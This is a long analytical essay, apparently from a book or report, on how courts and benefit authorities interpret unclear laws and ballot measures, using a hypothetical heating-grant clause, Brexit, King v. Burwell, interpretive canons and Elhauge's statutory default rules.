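One proposal is to interpret a measure's words as an ordinary voter would. That is fair to people who aren't lawyers, but courts don't always do it. In 1982 Californians passed an initiative that allowed an insanity defence only to defendants incapable of understanding what they were doing "and" of telling right from wrong. Most programmers would write code that required both conditions. In *People v. Skinner* (1985), the state's Supreme Court decided that "and" was a drafting error for "or", and that the measure was meant to bring back an English test from 1843. The Chief Justice dissented, arguing that nothing suggested voters had intended "and" to mean "or". Still, prosecutors and defence lawyers both praised the decision, and Gilbert points out that voters did not overturn it in the following 27 years. This may be because most of them didn't want the literal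 reading, or because they never noticed the decision.

With the heating grant, ordinary meaning doesn't help, since the 35 and the 25 both understood the words in an ordinary way.

An official pamphlet might help. These usually contain a neutral description of the measure and arguments from each side, and Staszewski reports an estimate that between 30% and 60% of people who go to the polls read them. If the neutral description said that wages count when the worker receives them, the authority would have a public statement, fixed before the vote, that everyone had a chance to read. That seems to me a decent reason to follow the description, because it gave people fair warning, but it isn't evidence that the 35 agreed.

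Arguments in the voters' pamphlet deserve less trust. A 1996 report on Oregon found that anyone could buy space for $500 and that nobody checked the claims. One campaign consultant explained that an advertisement can then cite what "the voters' pamphlet says" without mentioning that the campaign wrote it. A language model that searched the campaign record for confirmation would find the claim in both places and might treat them as independent sources. Opponents tend to warn of the worst things a measure could do, so a court that treated their warnings as evidence of the measure's meaning would give it the effects they campaigned against.

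### The people who wrote it

Staszewski argues that courts already follow the sponsors' intentions while claiming to follow the voters'. Sponsors choose the wording, often with lawyers who know how judges will read it, and they write the supporting arguments in the voter pamphlet. He wants judges to admit they do this and ask openly what the sponsors meant, much as they do with the sponsor of a bill.

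This would often give the programmer an answer, for example if the heating grant's sponsors had kept a note saying that they meant money earned. But following that note would let an unelected private group impose a policy that 65 voters in 100 oppose. The comparison with a bill's sponsor is also imperfect. McNollgast trusted floor managers because their colleagues could punish them for misleading statements, and the sponsors of an initiative have no such colleagues. Schacter warns that these sponsors can construct a "phantom popular intent" by using technical terms that judges will recognise but voters won't.

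Staszewski accepts that his approach makes the lack of accountability more obvious. To address this, he proposes changing the procedure before the vote so that sponsors have duties like those of an American government agency that makes regulations. They would have to deliberate in public and give reasons that a court could review. That might give officials a record worth consulting for future measures, but it would not help with measures already passed.

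### The voter in the middle

Gilbert thinks the search for popular intent makes sense if it means looking for the reading that would beat each of the others in a one-against-one vote, which political scientists call the Condorcet winner. Legislatures often have no Condorcet winner, because members trade votes across many subjects, which leads to voting cycles. Initiatives usually deal with one subject, so it may be possible to arrange the readings along a line, for instance from narrow to broad. If each voter likes a reading less the further it is from her favourite, the Condorcet winner is the favourite of the median voter, who has as many voters on one side of her as on the other.

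The median has to come from everyone who voted, including opponents. Gilbert illustrates this with a 2004 Michigan measure that recognised only the union of a man and a woman "as a marriage or similar union for any purpose". It was unclear whether this stopped public employers from giving health insurance to employees' same-sex partners. Suppose five voters are ordered from most liberal to most conservative, and the last three vote yes. Voter 3 thinks the measure bans only same-sex marriage, and Voter 4 thinks it bans the insurance too. Voter 4 is the median yes voter, but a majority, Voters 1, 2 and 3, prefer Voter 3's reading. Similarly, in a poll before the real vote, half of respondents favoured a ban on same-sex marriage, but over 60% opposed denying the benefits. The Michigan Supreme Court nevertheless held that the measure prohibited the benefits, as one of the measure's authors had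 argued after it passed.

Gilbert's method works well there because the median voter supported the measure, but it fails on the heating grant. The options can be arranged on a line with "no grant" in the middle, a grant for money received on one side and a grant for money earned on the other. This arrangement meets his conditions, with 25 voters at one end, 40 in the middle and 35 at the other, so the median voter voted no. Gilbert also says that a reading is not plausible if a majority would have preferred to keep the law as it was, which excludes both readings of a clause that has already passed.

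A court that had to choose could drop that condition and compare only the two readings. The 40 opponents would then decide the outcome. If 30 of them consider money received the lesser evil because it takes fewer officials to run, that reading wins by 55 to 45, even though most people who voted for the grant wanted money earned. Gilbert could defend this result, since the purpose of direct democracy is majority rule and opponents are voters too. But anyone who regards a measure as the work of those who voted for it will find it strange to let its opponents decide what it means.

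It is also hard to find out what the median voter wanted. Gilbert suggests opinion polls, but admits that they may come too late or raise more questions than they answer. Models that predict voters' answers would need checking against the same scarce evidence. The Michigan poll was useful because pollsters asked about insurance in August 2004, before the vote. They are unlikely to ask about details such as wages that arrive before a bank holiday.

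### Reading a measure narrowly

Other proposals set aside what voters wanted and focus on how cautious courts should be. According to Gilbert, Frickey would have judges try especially hard to avoid readings that might be unconstitutional, and read an initiative narrowly where it conflicts with existing law. He would also give extra force to canons such as lenity, which resolves doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. Staszewski reports that Schacter considered having courts read all initiatives narrowly but rejected the idea, partly because it would favour the status quo too strongly. She would have them do so only for measures that well-funded groups seem to have manipulated, and would let more people take part in court cases about what a measure means.

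Gilbert objects that this confuses what a measure means with whether initiatives are a good way to make law. If judges quietly narrow bad measures, voters never see the full results of what they passed and can't judge whether the initiative system works.

A narrow reading can also be hard to identify. For the mother with the early payday, counting money received is narrower, because it pays her less. For a neighbour who earns £1,600 a month and is also paid on 31 March for April, it is broader. She appears to have no income in April and gets £200, whereas counting money earned always puts her over the £1,500 limit and she gets nothing. Neither reading is narrower for everybody, so a programmer instructed to "read narrowly" still can't tell which one to use.

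### The 2016 vote to leave the European Union

On 23 June 2016, the United Kingdom voted by 51.9% to 48.1% to leave the European Union. The choice between leaving and remaining was clear, but neither the ballot paper nor the Act of Parliament that set up the referendum specified what should replace membership. Norway is outside the EU but inside its single market, so it must accept many EU rules and let EU citizens work there. Turkey is outside the EU but has a customs union with it, so most industrial goods cross the border without tariffs. The UK could have copied either arrangement, negotiated a looser trade agreement, or left with no agreement.

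The Brexit campaign didn't settle whether leaving the EU would mean leaving the single market. David Cameron, the prime minister, who wanted to remain, and Michael Gove, a leading Leave campaigner, both said it would. A smaller group, the Leave Alliance, wanted the UK to stay in the single market at first, on terms like Norway's.

Afterwards, politicians claimed different mandates. Theresa May, Cameron's successor, said in January 2017 that people had voted to control immigration and their own laws, and that staying in the single market would in effect mean not leaving at all. The Labour opposition accepted the result but denied that it was a mandate for her terms, and from 2018 proposed a permanent customs union. Some MPs from both main parties argued that such a narrow result called for a close relationship with the EU, like Norway's. Nigel Farage's Brexit Party held that voters had ordered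 the government to leave, with or without an agreement. Campaigners for another referendum replied that nobody had voted for any particular terms, so the public should approve them or choose to stay. Their opponents said this would overturn a decision the government had promised to carry out. The Scottish government pointed out that 62% of voters in Scotland had chosen to remain.

The heating grant arithmetic shows how little the referendum result could settle between these claims. Assuming that everyone who voted Remain preferred staying to every form of exit, a given form would lack a majority against staying even if just one Leave voter in about 27 preferred staying to it. If practically all Leave voters preferred any exit to membership, every form had a majority, and the referendum had left the government to choose among them. People who said that voters had delegated the terms were assuming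 something like this, which the ballot couldn't confirm or refute.

Parliament also failed to agree. In early 2019 the House of Commons rejected May's withdrawal agreement three times. MPs also voted on eight alternatives in March and four in April, and none won a majority. A customs union came closest, losing by 273 to 276, while leaving without an agreement lost by 160 to 400. In December, Boris Johnson won a general election on a revised agreement that took the country out of both the single market and the customs union. His supporters treated the election as a mandate for that agreement. Critics noted that his party had won 44% of the vote, less than the combined share of the parties that wanted another referendum.

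Britain left the EU on 31 January 2020, but that did not settle whether a customs program should charge duty on a car from Germany once the transition period ended that December. The two sides settled this in a trade agreement they concluded on Christmas Eve, which exempted the car from duty if enough of it had been made in the EU or Britain.

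## Theories of interpretation applied to one unclear clause

American lawyers have developed four main methods for choosing between readings of an unclear law: textualism, intentionalism, purposivism and dynamic interpretation. The methods differ in which evidence counts, so a programmer who asked a lawyer from each school about the same clause could get conflicting answers. Lawyers seldom describe these methods as step-by-step procedures, and most would want to qualify any such description, but a programmer needs to know where to start, which documents to consult and when to stop.

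### The four procedures

Textualists follow what the words convey to a reasonable reader. *Reading Law* (2012), by Scalia and Bryan Garner, specifies a reader at the time the text was written. A textualist starts with ordinary usage, often as a dictionary records it, then reads the rest of the statute and applies canons of interpretation. She doesn't consult committee reports to learn what the committee wanted. She stops when one reading is clearly better as a matter of language, even if it seems to work against the law's overall purpose. *Traditional and Computational Canons* (Martínez, 2025) explains that textualists disagree about whose understanding matters. Justice Amy Coney Barrett has an ordinary speaker of English in mind, while Scalia and Garner pictured a well-informed reader.

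Intentionalists want to know what the people who enacted a law meant or decided. They also begin with the text, but they go on to committee reports, debates and rejected drafts, and stop when these reveal a choice. When the records reveal no choice, Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, suggested in 1983 that the judge should imagine how the enacting legislators would have wanted the law to apply to the case.

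Purposivists follow a formula from Henry Hart and Albert Sacks's teaching materials, *The Legal Process* (1958). The court first decides what purpose to attribute to the statute, assuming that legislators are "reasonable persons pursuing reasonable purposes reasonably". It then chooses the meaning that best achieves this purpose. The words must be able to bear that meaning, and the court must respect any policy that requires the legislature to speak plainly, for example before it makes something a crime. A purposivist may read a committee report to learn what problem the legislature wanted to solve, but doesn't have to follow the committee's view of a particular case.

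William Eskridge proposed the fourth method in a 1987 article, *Dynamic Statutory Interpretation*, and later in a book with the same title. Under this method, a judge considers the text, what the enactors expected, and what has happened since. The judge normally follows the text if it is clear. If it is unclear, and society or the law has changed in ways the enactors did not expect, the judge gives the most weight to present circumstances.

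| Method | Evidence, in order | Stops when | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textualism | Usage at the time of the vote, the rest of the statute, canons | One reading is clearly better as language | What a reader would have understood |
| Intentionalism | Text, then reports, debates and rejected drafts | The record shows a choice | What the enactors decided, or probably would have |
| Purposivism | Text and history to find a purpose, then the meanings the words can bear | One of those meanings serves the purpose best | The reading that makes the law work |
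| Dynamic interpretation | Text, the enactors' expectations, later changes | The text is clear, or the judge has weighed all three | The best reading at present |

### Running them on the heating grant

Suppose the heating grant is ten years old and officials have found four pieces of evidence about "income in a month":

- A dictionary from the year of the vote defines income as "money that a person receives, especially regularly, for work or from investments".
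- The statute opens with a purpose clause: "The purpose of this Act is to help households with low earnings to pay for heating."
- The committee that wrote the bill explained in its report that wages would count on the day the employer paid them, because officials could check that date in payroll records. It added that nearly all employers paid on a fixed day each month.
- Four in ten workers now draw their wages through an app, on any day they like after earning them.

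As before, the mother with the early payday gets £200 over the two months if the authority counts money received, and £400 if it counts money earned.

A textualist would look to the dictionary, which favours reading "income" as money received. She would probably infer that the drafters meant something different by "earnings" in the purpose clause than by "income" in the clause about payment, so the purpose clause's reference to low earnings would not persuade her that "income" means money earned. She would ignore the committee's report and the new apps, and the mother would get £200.

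An intentionalist also reaches £200, but his reason is that the committee chose the payment date. If he is looking for the meaning the enactors intended, he can stop there. If he wants to know what they would have decided about this mother, he has to consider that the committee assumed fixed paydays. Its members might have made an exception for a payday moved by a bank holiday, or they might equally have refused because they wanted a rule that officials could check easily.

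A purposivist would start from the purpose clause. The mother's earnings are low in both months, so counting money earned serves the purpose better, and the words allow that reading. She would get £400. He would see the committee's preference for payroll dates as an administrative detail. However, another purposivist might think that cheap administration was one of the law's purposes, and the same procedure would then give her £200.

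Under dynamic interpretation, the answer can change over time. In the first year, the dictionary and the report agree and nothing has changed, so the mother gets £200. Ten years later, a worker who earns £1,600 a month, too much to qualify, can leave March's wages in the app until 1 April. He then appears to have no income in March and collects £200, and he can repeat this every other month. Counting money received no longer does what the committee expected, so a follower of Eskridge would probably count money earned instead, even though the legislature hasn't amended the clause.

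| Method | The mother's grant in the first year | Her grant ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Textualism | £200 | £200 |
| Intentionalism | £200 | £200 |
| Purposivism | £400 | £400 |
| Dynamic interpretation | £200 | £400 |

The four methods give most applicants the same result. Someone who earns £1,100 a month and is paid on the 15th gets £400 over two months under all four, and someone who earns £1,600 a month and is paid on the same day gets nothing.

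Small changes to the evidence show what each method depends on. If the committee had written that wages count in the month people do the work, the intentionalist would switch to money earned, while the textualist would not. Without the purpose clause, the purposivist would have to work from a report that mostly discusses payroll records, and he might switch to money received. If the dictionary had listed both meanings, the textualist could have relied only on the contrast between "earnings" and "income", which is a weak reason to refuse someone £200.

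Eskridge's method also creates more work for the authority than textualism does. Under textualism, a program that is right on its first day stays right until the legislature amends the clause, but under Eskridge's method the authority has to keep checking how employers pay people and reconsider the program when that changes.

### Which method is most democratic?

Supporters of each of the four methods claim that it respects democracy. Textualists point out that elected legislators make law only by voting on a text. Scalia wrote in 2015 that only the enacted terms bind people, not "the unenacted will of our lawmakers." A member who disliked the committee's rule about payment dates had no chance to vote against it, because it appeared only in the report.

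Critics reply that textualists make choices too, such as which dictionary to use and how much context to consider, and then present the result as something the language required. Scalia and Garner conceded that a wilful judge could use textualism to get the result he wanted, and that a conscientious one might unconsciously favour evidence for the result he preferred. They still thought textualism left judges less freedom than the alternatives. Scalia argued that the legislature should amend laws that turn out badly.

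Intentionalists think obedience requires more than this. An official who knows what the elected members decided but follows a dictionary instead doesn't seem to be serving them. Scalia objected in *A Matter of Interpretation* (1997) that people can't obey intentions nobody has told them about. He compared government by unexpressed intent to Nero's supposed practice of posting edicts too high on the pillars for anyone to read. This is a strong objection to punishing people on the basis of a committee report. It has less force for the heating grant, because few claimants read the statute either. They rely on the authority's website, which can explain a payment-date rule wherever the rule came from.

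The argument for purposivism is that voters judge legislators by whether their laws work, so a court whose reading of a law defeats its aim makes elections less meaningful. But legislators also vote for limits on their aims. Scalia observed that "no law pursues just one purpose at all costs", and the £1,500 threshold is an example, since it excludes families who earn £1,510 and struggle with their bills. Hart and Sacks can answer that a judge could never raise the threshold under their formula, because "£1,500" can't mean "£1,600". That protects the clear parts of the text, but a purposivist still has a lot of freedom to choose the purpose when reading the unclear parts, which are the parts that trouble a programmer.

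Eskridge argued that a court doesn't defy legislators when it adapts an unclear law to circumstances they didn't foresee. Here, the legislators who passed the grant never considered wage apps, and many of the people who now pay for it or depend on it had no vote at the time. The obvious objection is that unelected judges, or in this case an authority's software team, would be changing the law without a vote.

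Eskridge replies that a legislature can overrule a reading it dislikes, and in 1991 he showed that the US Congress did so more often than scholars had assumed. But in 2014 he and Matthew Christiansen reported that such overrides had become much rarer after 1998. This is a problem for Scalia as well, since he also relied on Congress to correct mistakes.

### Canons and their opposites

Lawyers divide canons into linguistic ones, which describe how people use words, and substantive ones, which favour certain legal results. Martínez gives real examples of the linguistic kind, including *expressio unius*, which holds that mentioning some things implies leaving out others. In *Tate v. Ogg* (1938), Virginia's highest court held that a state law against letting any "horse, mule, cattle, hog, sheep, or goat" run loose on enclosed land didn't apply to dogs or fowl.

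*Ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind") limits general words at the end of a list to things like those already listed. A Pittsburgh school policy banned knives, firearms, several other listed weapons and any other "tool, instrument or implement capable of inflicting serious bodily injury". A Pennsylvania court ruled in 2017 that a sharpened pencil was not a weapon under this policy, because the listed items had metal blades, fired projectiles or were otherwise traditional weapons.

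Karl Llewellyn, a law professor, argued in 1950 that for nearly every canon, judges could find another that supported the opposite result. He printed canons in two columns, labelled "thrust" and "parry". The parry to *expressio unius* is that a list may only give examples. The parry to *ejusdem generis* is that the general words must add something. Virginia's highest court took this view in 1918, when it decided that bread qualified under a law that let people sell ice, wood, meat, milk and "other family supplies of a perishable nature" without a pedlar's licence.

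Both canons in a pair can be sound, because some lists are meant to be complete and others aren't. A café's list of sandwiches is normally complete, but a packing list that mentions pyjamas and a toothbrush doesn't forbid packing socks. Readers can tell the difference because they know what menus and packing lists are for. A canon that refers only to "lists" omits this knowledge, which readers need to apply it correctly.

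The heating grant can produce the same kind of conflict. Suppose another section defines a self-employed person's income in a month as "the profit earned in that month". One lawyer applies *expressio unius* and argues that the legislature chose money earned for the self-employed only, so employees' wages must count when they receive them. Another applies the presumption that a word keeps its meaning throughout a statute and concludes that "income" means money earned for employees too. A programmer who encoded both canons would have to rank them, just as she would with two conflicting statutes.

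Defenders of canons think Llewellyn exaggerated. Scalia said canons were so commonsensical that nobody would criticise them if they weren't in Latin. Michael Sinclair examined the cases behind some of Llewellyn's pairs and concluded that those cases undermined the claim that judges can pick a canon to suit any end.

### A tax credit that depended on four words

The US Supreme Court's decision in *King v. Burwell* (2015) shows how much the choice of method can matter. The Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law known as Obamacare, required every state to set up an exchange, a marketplace where people can compare and buy insurance. If a state didn't, the federal government had to set up "such Exchange" there. The Act also offered a tax credit to people with low and middle incomes who bought insurance through "an Exchange established by the State".

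Only 16 states and the District of Columbia set up their own exchanges. The tax agency's regulation gave the credit to eligible buyers on every exchange, and four Virginians who didn't want insurance challenged it. Without the credit, insurance would have cost them more than 8% of their income, and the Act would not have required them to buy it. A victory for them would have affected about five or six million people in 34 states, according to Justia's *King v. Burwell* (2015). In software, the dispute was over one condition, whether the program that calculates the credit should check who set up the exchange.

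In *King v. Burwell*, the Court ruled by six votes to three that the tax credits were also available on federal exchanges. Chief Justice Roberts began with the text and accepted that clear language would have ended the case, but he found the phrase "established by the State" ambiguous in context. The words "such Exchange" suggested that a federal exchange was meant to be the same thing as a state one. The Act also required every exchange to provide a calculator showing the price of insurance after the credit, which would make little sense if buyers on federal exchanges could never receive it.

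Roberts turned to what he called the legislative plan only after that. The Act combined three reforms. Insurers had to accept everyone and ignore their health when setting prices, most people had to buy insurance or make a payment, and the credits made insurance affordable. Washington State had tried the first reform without the others in 1993. Premiums rose by 78% over three years, and by 1999 all but two of its 19 private insurers had left the market. On the federal exchanges, about 87% of buyers used the credit in 2014. One study predicted that removing the credit would raise premiums by 47% and cut enrolment by 70%. Roberts thought it implausible that Congress had meant to cause this.

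As Brookings recounts, Scalia argued in his dissent that the federal health secretary was not a "State", which the Act defined as the fifty states and the District of Columbia. He counted seven places where the Act mentioned an "Exchange established by the State" in connection with tax credits, while other provisions referred simply to an "Exchange". Congress had written that an overseas territory with an exchange "shall be treated as a State", so it knew how to extend the word when it wanted to. He also disputed the majority's account of the Act's purpose, arguing that the Act encouraged states to run their own exchanges and that the threat of losing the credits would have been a powerful reason to do so.

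Roberts replied that Congress had provided for states that refused. In a passage that the New York Times quoted, he wrote that the whole point of the provision was "to create a federal fallback".

Much of the argument resembles Llewellyn's two columns of opposing canons. Scalia relied on the canon that every word should have some effect, since "by the State" would have none if all exchanges counted. Roberts answered that this canon is not absolute and was a poor guide to an Act so carelessly drafted that it had three sections numbered 1563. Scalia also pointed out that the majority's reading caused trouble elsewhere in the Act, where the same phrase clearly meant a state's own exchange. Roberts replied that a phrase can mean different things in different places.

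Roberts turned to the plan only after finding the text unclear, and he took the plan from the text, so the case was not simply a win for purposivism over textualism. He did not base his decision on committee reports or debates (Bagley, 2015, *Symposium*), so the case hardly tested intentionalism. A dynamic interpreter might have added that far more states refused than the challengers believed Congress had expected.

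Some critics also doubted that Scalia's dissent was good textualism. Dorf on Law's *Justice Scalia's King v Burwell Dissent Degrades His Textualist "Brand"* (2015) quotes Scalia's statement that "the good textualist is not a literalist", and argues that he gave no weight to the context that mattered most. If that is right, an authority could not have settled the tax credit question by telling its programmers, or a language model, to follow textualism, because textualists could have written the condition either way.

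### What drafters know about canons

One defence of canons is that drafters write with them in mind, so canons reveal what the enactors meant. Abbe Gluck and Lisa Bressman tested this by asking the same 137 congressional staff members which interpretive rules they knew and used.

The answers, published in 2013, were mixed. Many staff took *ejusdem generis* into account when drafting, even if some didn't think of it as a rule. But more than half said they rarely or never used dictionaries. Staff also said they sometimes repeat themselves deliberately, to reassure a legislator or an interest group that a bill covers their concern. So an apparently redundant phrase is weak evidence that Congress wanted it to change the result, which counts against part of Scalia's argument in *King*. Different committees may also write different parts of a long bill, so a word is less likely to keep one meaning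 throughout.

The survey covered only one legislature. Canons might predict drafters' intentions better in Britain, where a central office of specialist lawyers drafts the government's bills. The survey's participants were also staff, not the members who voted, and they described their own habits.

Textualists can accept these findings without giving up canons. Barrett argued in 2017 that textualists see themselves as agents of the people rather than of Congress, and so should read laws as ordinary English speakers do. On that view, it doesn't matter whether drafters use dictionaries. But this defence of canons depends on how readers understand legal texts, which researchers can also test.

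### How far readers agree

Martínez first measured how much judges rely on these tools. He found that the share of opinions mentioning "plain meaning" or similar terms had grown over several decades, across more than two million published federal and state opinions. Judges now cite dictionaries in about 20% of US Supreme Court cases and 10% of federal trial court cases, compared with under 5% in the 1960s. He expects judges to need such tools even more now that the Supreme Court, in *Loper Bright* (2024), has told courts to stop deferring to agencies' readings of statutes.

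He then ran an experiment whose main analyses he had registered in advance. It used 180 real disputes in which a judge claimed to follow the plain meaning of a statute, contract or other legal text. In 140 of them, the judge had chosen one canon over its opposite, with seven of Llewellyn's pairs covered and ten cases for each side of a pair. In the other 40, the judge had relied on dictionaries, earlier judgments or the court's own reading. Each participant answered a yes-or-no question about each of eight disputes and stated how confident they were. One question, based on *Tate v. Ogg*, was whether a law about horses and goats made it unlawful to let a turkey run loose.

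| | Lawyers | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,373 | 4,533 |
| Average share who chose the more popular reading | 77.3% | 74.7% |
| Cases in which the judge had chosen that reading | 143 of 180 | 139 of 180 |
| Average confidence in their own answer | 89.4% | 86.5% |

Around 105 lawyers answered each question, and on average 77% chose the more popular of the two answers. If they had all tossed coins, that average would have been about 54%, because the more popular answer can't get less than half the votes. The large difference is evidence against the view that canons always cancel out. But roughly a quarter of readers disagreed with the majority, and people were usually confident whichever side they took. So an official's sense that a clause is obvious is weak evidence that other people read it the same way.

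Agreement with the judge's result varied widely between canons. When a judge relied on the difference between "may" and "shall", 94% of lawyers agreed with the result on average. When a judge used *ejusdem generis* to narrow a general term, only 45% of lawyers and 39% of lay readers agreed. Yet many congressional drafters told Gluck and Bressman that they have *ejusdem generis* in mind, which makes it hard for this canon to serve both intention and ordinary meaning. A drafter may add "or other implement" to a list of weapons, expecting courts to read it narrowly, while most of the public thinks it covers a pencil.

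Martínez also considered whether judges use canons to disguise their policy preferences. He found that judges matched the majority of lawyers about as often as lawyers correctly predicted each other's answers, which suggests that most of the judges' mismatches were honest mistakes. This is reasonable evidence about the canons judges choose, but it can't exclude bias at an earlier stage, such as in the Supreme Court's choice of which cases to hear.

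The study has other limits. All the judges had claimed the text was clear, so agreement would probably be lower in cases where the court admitted ambiguity. Martínez also left out disputes that involved very long provisions or several scattered ones, because they wouldn't fit into a survey. Both sides in *King v. Burwell* argued from provisions spread across a 900-page Act, and complicated benefit rules often raise the same difficulty. Since participants said what a text meant and not how the court should rule, their agreement doesn't show that following plain meaning is the right method.

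Lawyers and lay readers favoured the same reading in 146 of the 180 cases, but lawyers correctly guessed what most lay readers would think in only 56% of their attempts, compared with 67% for lay readers. An authority that wants the ordinary meaning of "income in a month" would therefore do better to ask the public than its legal department. During the hearing in *Facebook v. Duguid*, a case about automatic telephone diallers, Roberts similarly wondered whether the most useful approach might be to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English.

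Such a poll would cost little compared with building a benefits system, but 100 people may be too few, because a 60–40 split among them would only just rule out an evenly divided public. The authority would also have to describe the early payday without hinting at an answer, and decide how large a majority is needed to call a meaning plain.

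## Deciding when the evidence of intent runs out

An official can apply her preferred method of interpretation carefully and still not know whether "income in a month" means money earned or money received. The dictionary may list both meanings, the committee may have written nothing useful, and a poll of 100 people may split 52 to 48. The program still has to pay or refuse the mother's claim for March, when two wage payments reached her account.

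Lawyers handle such cases with default rules, which settle the outcome when the evidence of intent does not. For example, if a contract doesn't specify when the buyer must pay, payment is due on delivery. Courts apply this rule because they think most buyers and sellers would want it, without claiming that this buyer and seller agreed to it. In *Statutory Default Rules* (2008), the legal scholar Einer Elhauge applies the same idea to statutes. He reports that most American law professors think a judge who runs out of evidence has to choose the reading she considers best. He thinks she can still serve the legislature by using rules that minimize its dissatisfaction on average. Some of these rules are based on estimates of what the legislature would want, and others are meant to provoke it into making its wishes clear.

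### Estimating what the legislature would want

The estimating rules are meant to identify what Elhauge calls enactable preferences, meaning what the legislative process would have produced if the question had come up. That depends on committees, vetoes and the need for re-election as well as on members' opinions. An official can estimate these preferences from weaker evidence than she would need to establish what a word meant. Suppose the majority that passed the heating grant also passed three other benefits that count wages in the month people earn them. Those benefits are decent evidence of how the members would have voted, though they prove little about the meaning of "income" in the grant.

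The best estimate isn't always the most probable reading. Suppose "dependent child" could mean a child under 16, under 18 or under 20, and the authority thinks the chances that the legislature would have chosen these limits are 35%, 25% and 40%. If legislators mind an error in proportion to its size in years, the average errors are:

- under 16: 0.25 × 2 + 0.40 × 4 = 2.1 years
- under 18: 0.35 × 2 + 0.40 × 2 = 1.5 years
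- under 20: 0.35 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.9 years

The middle limit is the best choice even though it is the least likely to be right. Elhauge (2002), in *Preference-Estimating Statutory Default Rules*, proves that the middle option is best whenever it lies between the extremes and no option has a probability above one half. He admits that courts rarely have such percentages in mind, and suggests that they lean towards middle options when several seem plausible. Garrett (2009), in *Preferences, Laws, and Default Rules*, finds the proof persuasive but sees "an air of unreality" in it, and notes that people disagree about what counts as moderate. The rule also needs options that lie along a line, so it can't help with two readings of "income" that have nothing between them.

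### Past preferences or present ones

When the enactors and the present legislature would want different things, Elhauge follows the present legislature if official action reliably shows what it prefers. He argues that the enactors themselves would agree to this. Under his rule, the views of the legislature of 2000 would settle doubts that arose that year about any statute in force, including those from 1900. In exchange, its views would not settle doubts about its own statutes in 2100, when its members and nearly all their voters would be dead. Elhauge thinks any legislature would prefer influence over the laws its voters currently live under.

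His rule is narrower than Eskridge's dynamic interpretation. It applies only to unclear text, and it requires a court to rely on evidence, such as a regulation or a later statute on a related subject, rather than on its own sense of public values. If a new water-bill grant counted wages when people earned them, that might be enough to settle the same question for the heating grant.

Garrett doubts that legislators would accept this trade. They put far more work into the bills they hope to pass than into old laws, and they often leave an important provision unclear because they can't agree on it. They expect to continue the dispute before agencies and courts, and probably don't mean to let their successors decide it. By Elhauge's own count, 80% of American state legislatures have told courts, directly or indirectly, to consider the enactors' intent and the legislative history. Garrett knows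 of none that has told courts to follow present preferences. Elhauge concedes that a legislature would like to influence old statutes while it sits and its own statutes afterwards, but he objects that this would be unfair to other legislatures. That may be so, but his rule then rests on fairness between legislatures as well as on what the enactors want.

Garrett also argues that there is often no answer to what a legislature would pass today, because legislators' votes depend so much on what else is in the bill. Both main candidates in the 2008 presidential election had voted against money for American troops in Iraq because of other provisions in the same bills. An official who studies the legislators who passed the law at least has a real vote to investigate.

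Relying on present preferences seems especially risky when an authority automates its own decisions. Elhauge wants courts to rely on agencies as a guide to present politics, but an agency can't defer to itself, so he tells it to consider political evidence more freely than a court would. A minister who wanted to save money could then claim that today's legislature prefers to count money received, and have a programmer switch to the payment-date column without a vote. American courts gave agencies much of this freedom until *Loper Bright*, and Elhauge thought his theory explained why they did.

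### Provoking the legislature to speak

If nobody can estimate the preferences of either the enacting or the current legislature with much confidence, Elhauge (2002), in *Preference-Eliciting Statutory Default Rules*, sometimes recommends a reading that the legislature probably doesn't want. He limits this to cases where the legislature is much more likely to correct that reading, if it is wrong, than to correct the alternative, and where the harm done before the correction is acceptable.

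The main example is lenity, the canon that favours criminal defendants. Suppose a court thinks there is a 60% chance that the legislature would prefer a broad reading of a crime. If the court reads the law broadly and is wrong, the people with most reason to complain are in prison, so the legislature might correct the error only 5% of the time. If the court reads it narrowly and is wrong, prosecutors will complain, and the legislature might correct the error 70% of the time. With these invented figures, the broad reading leaves a lasting error in 0.4 × 0.95 = 38% of such cases and the narrow reading in 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%, so the narrow reading serves the legislature better in the end, even though it is less likely to be the one the legislature would prefer.

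Overlawyered's *Justice Scalia on the rule of lenity in U.S. v. Santos, 2008* (2014) quotes Scalia similarly arguing that lenity puts "the weight of inertia" on the side best able to get Congress to speak more clearly. Lenity also has older justifications that don't depend on prediction, namely that people should have fair warning of what is a crime and that only a legislature should create crimes.

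The weak part of Elhauge's case is predicting how often the legislature will correct a court. In the example, the narrow reading does better only if the legislature corrects more than about 37% of wrongly narrow readings. He estimates that Congress overrides 6–8% of courts' readings of statutes overall. He expects a much higher rate where a powerful group loses, and uses 60–90% as an illustration, but Garrett points out that no data support those figures. Elhauge also cites *Hamdan*, where Congress overrode the Supreme Court after it read unclear statutes in favour of detainees at Guantanamo Bay. In another of his examples, the Court stopped a dam to protect a small fish, and Congress responded by creating a procedure for exemptions. But Garrett notes that both the majority and the dissent openly called on Congress to act, so the choice of canon may have made little difference.

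Adrian Vermeule, a legal scholar whose *Judging under Uncertainty* (2006) asks what judges can realistically manage, adds that judges don't act as one body, a point Garrett repeats. If only some of them try to provoke the legislature, it may never feel enough pressure to write clearer laws, while defendants get different results in different courtrooms. Elhauge replies that the method doesn't need every judge to cooperate and that the Supreme Court can create most of the pressure. A national benefits program doesn't have this problem, because one authority controls all its decisions.

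### Doubt in the claimant's favour

A similar argument supports paying benefit claimants when the law is unclear. If the heating grant program wrongly refuses families with early paydays, the people harmed are scattered, poor and mostly unaware of each other. If it wrongly pays them, the finance ministry will see the cost and can ask for an amendment. Some courts read benefit laws this way for certain groups. In *Brown v. Gardner* (1994), the US Supreme Court said that doubt about how to interpret veterans' benefits law should be resolved in the veteran's favour.

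But American veterans have effective lobbyists, so that rule may reflect gratitude more than political weakness. Garrett makes a related point about the canon favouring Indian tribes, some of which now have money and political influence. A designer who builds such a preference into software would have to keep checking whether the group still needs it.

A more serious objection is that favouring claimants, like reading a measure narrowly, may not identify one reading to apply. The mother gets more if "income" means money earned, but her neighbour on £1,600 a month gets a grant only if it means money received. A program that resolves every doubt for the claimant gives the mother the larger amount and the neighbour a grant, although no single reading of the clause allows both.

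### Paying, refusing or asking for a ruling

The authority can also ask a court, a minister or the legislature to settle the meaning. This suits a problem that nobody foresaw, because there may be no hidden preference to draw out. *Bond v. United States and Information-Forcing Defaults* makes a similar contrast for contracts. Some default rules push a party to reveal what it knows, while other contract terms appoint a third party to fill in the details after events that neither side had special knowledge about. The arrival of wage apps was such an event for the heating grant.

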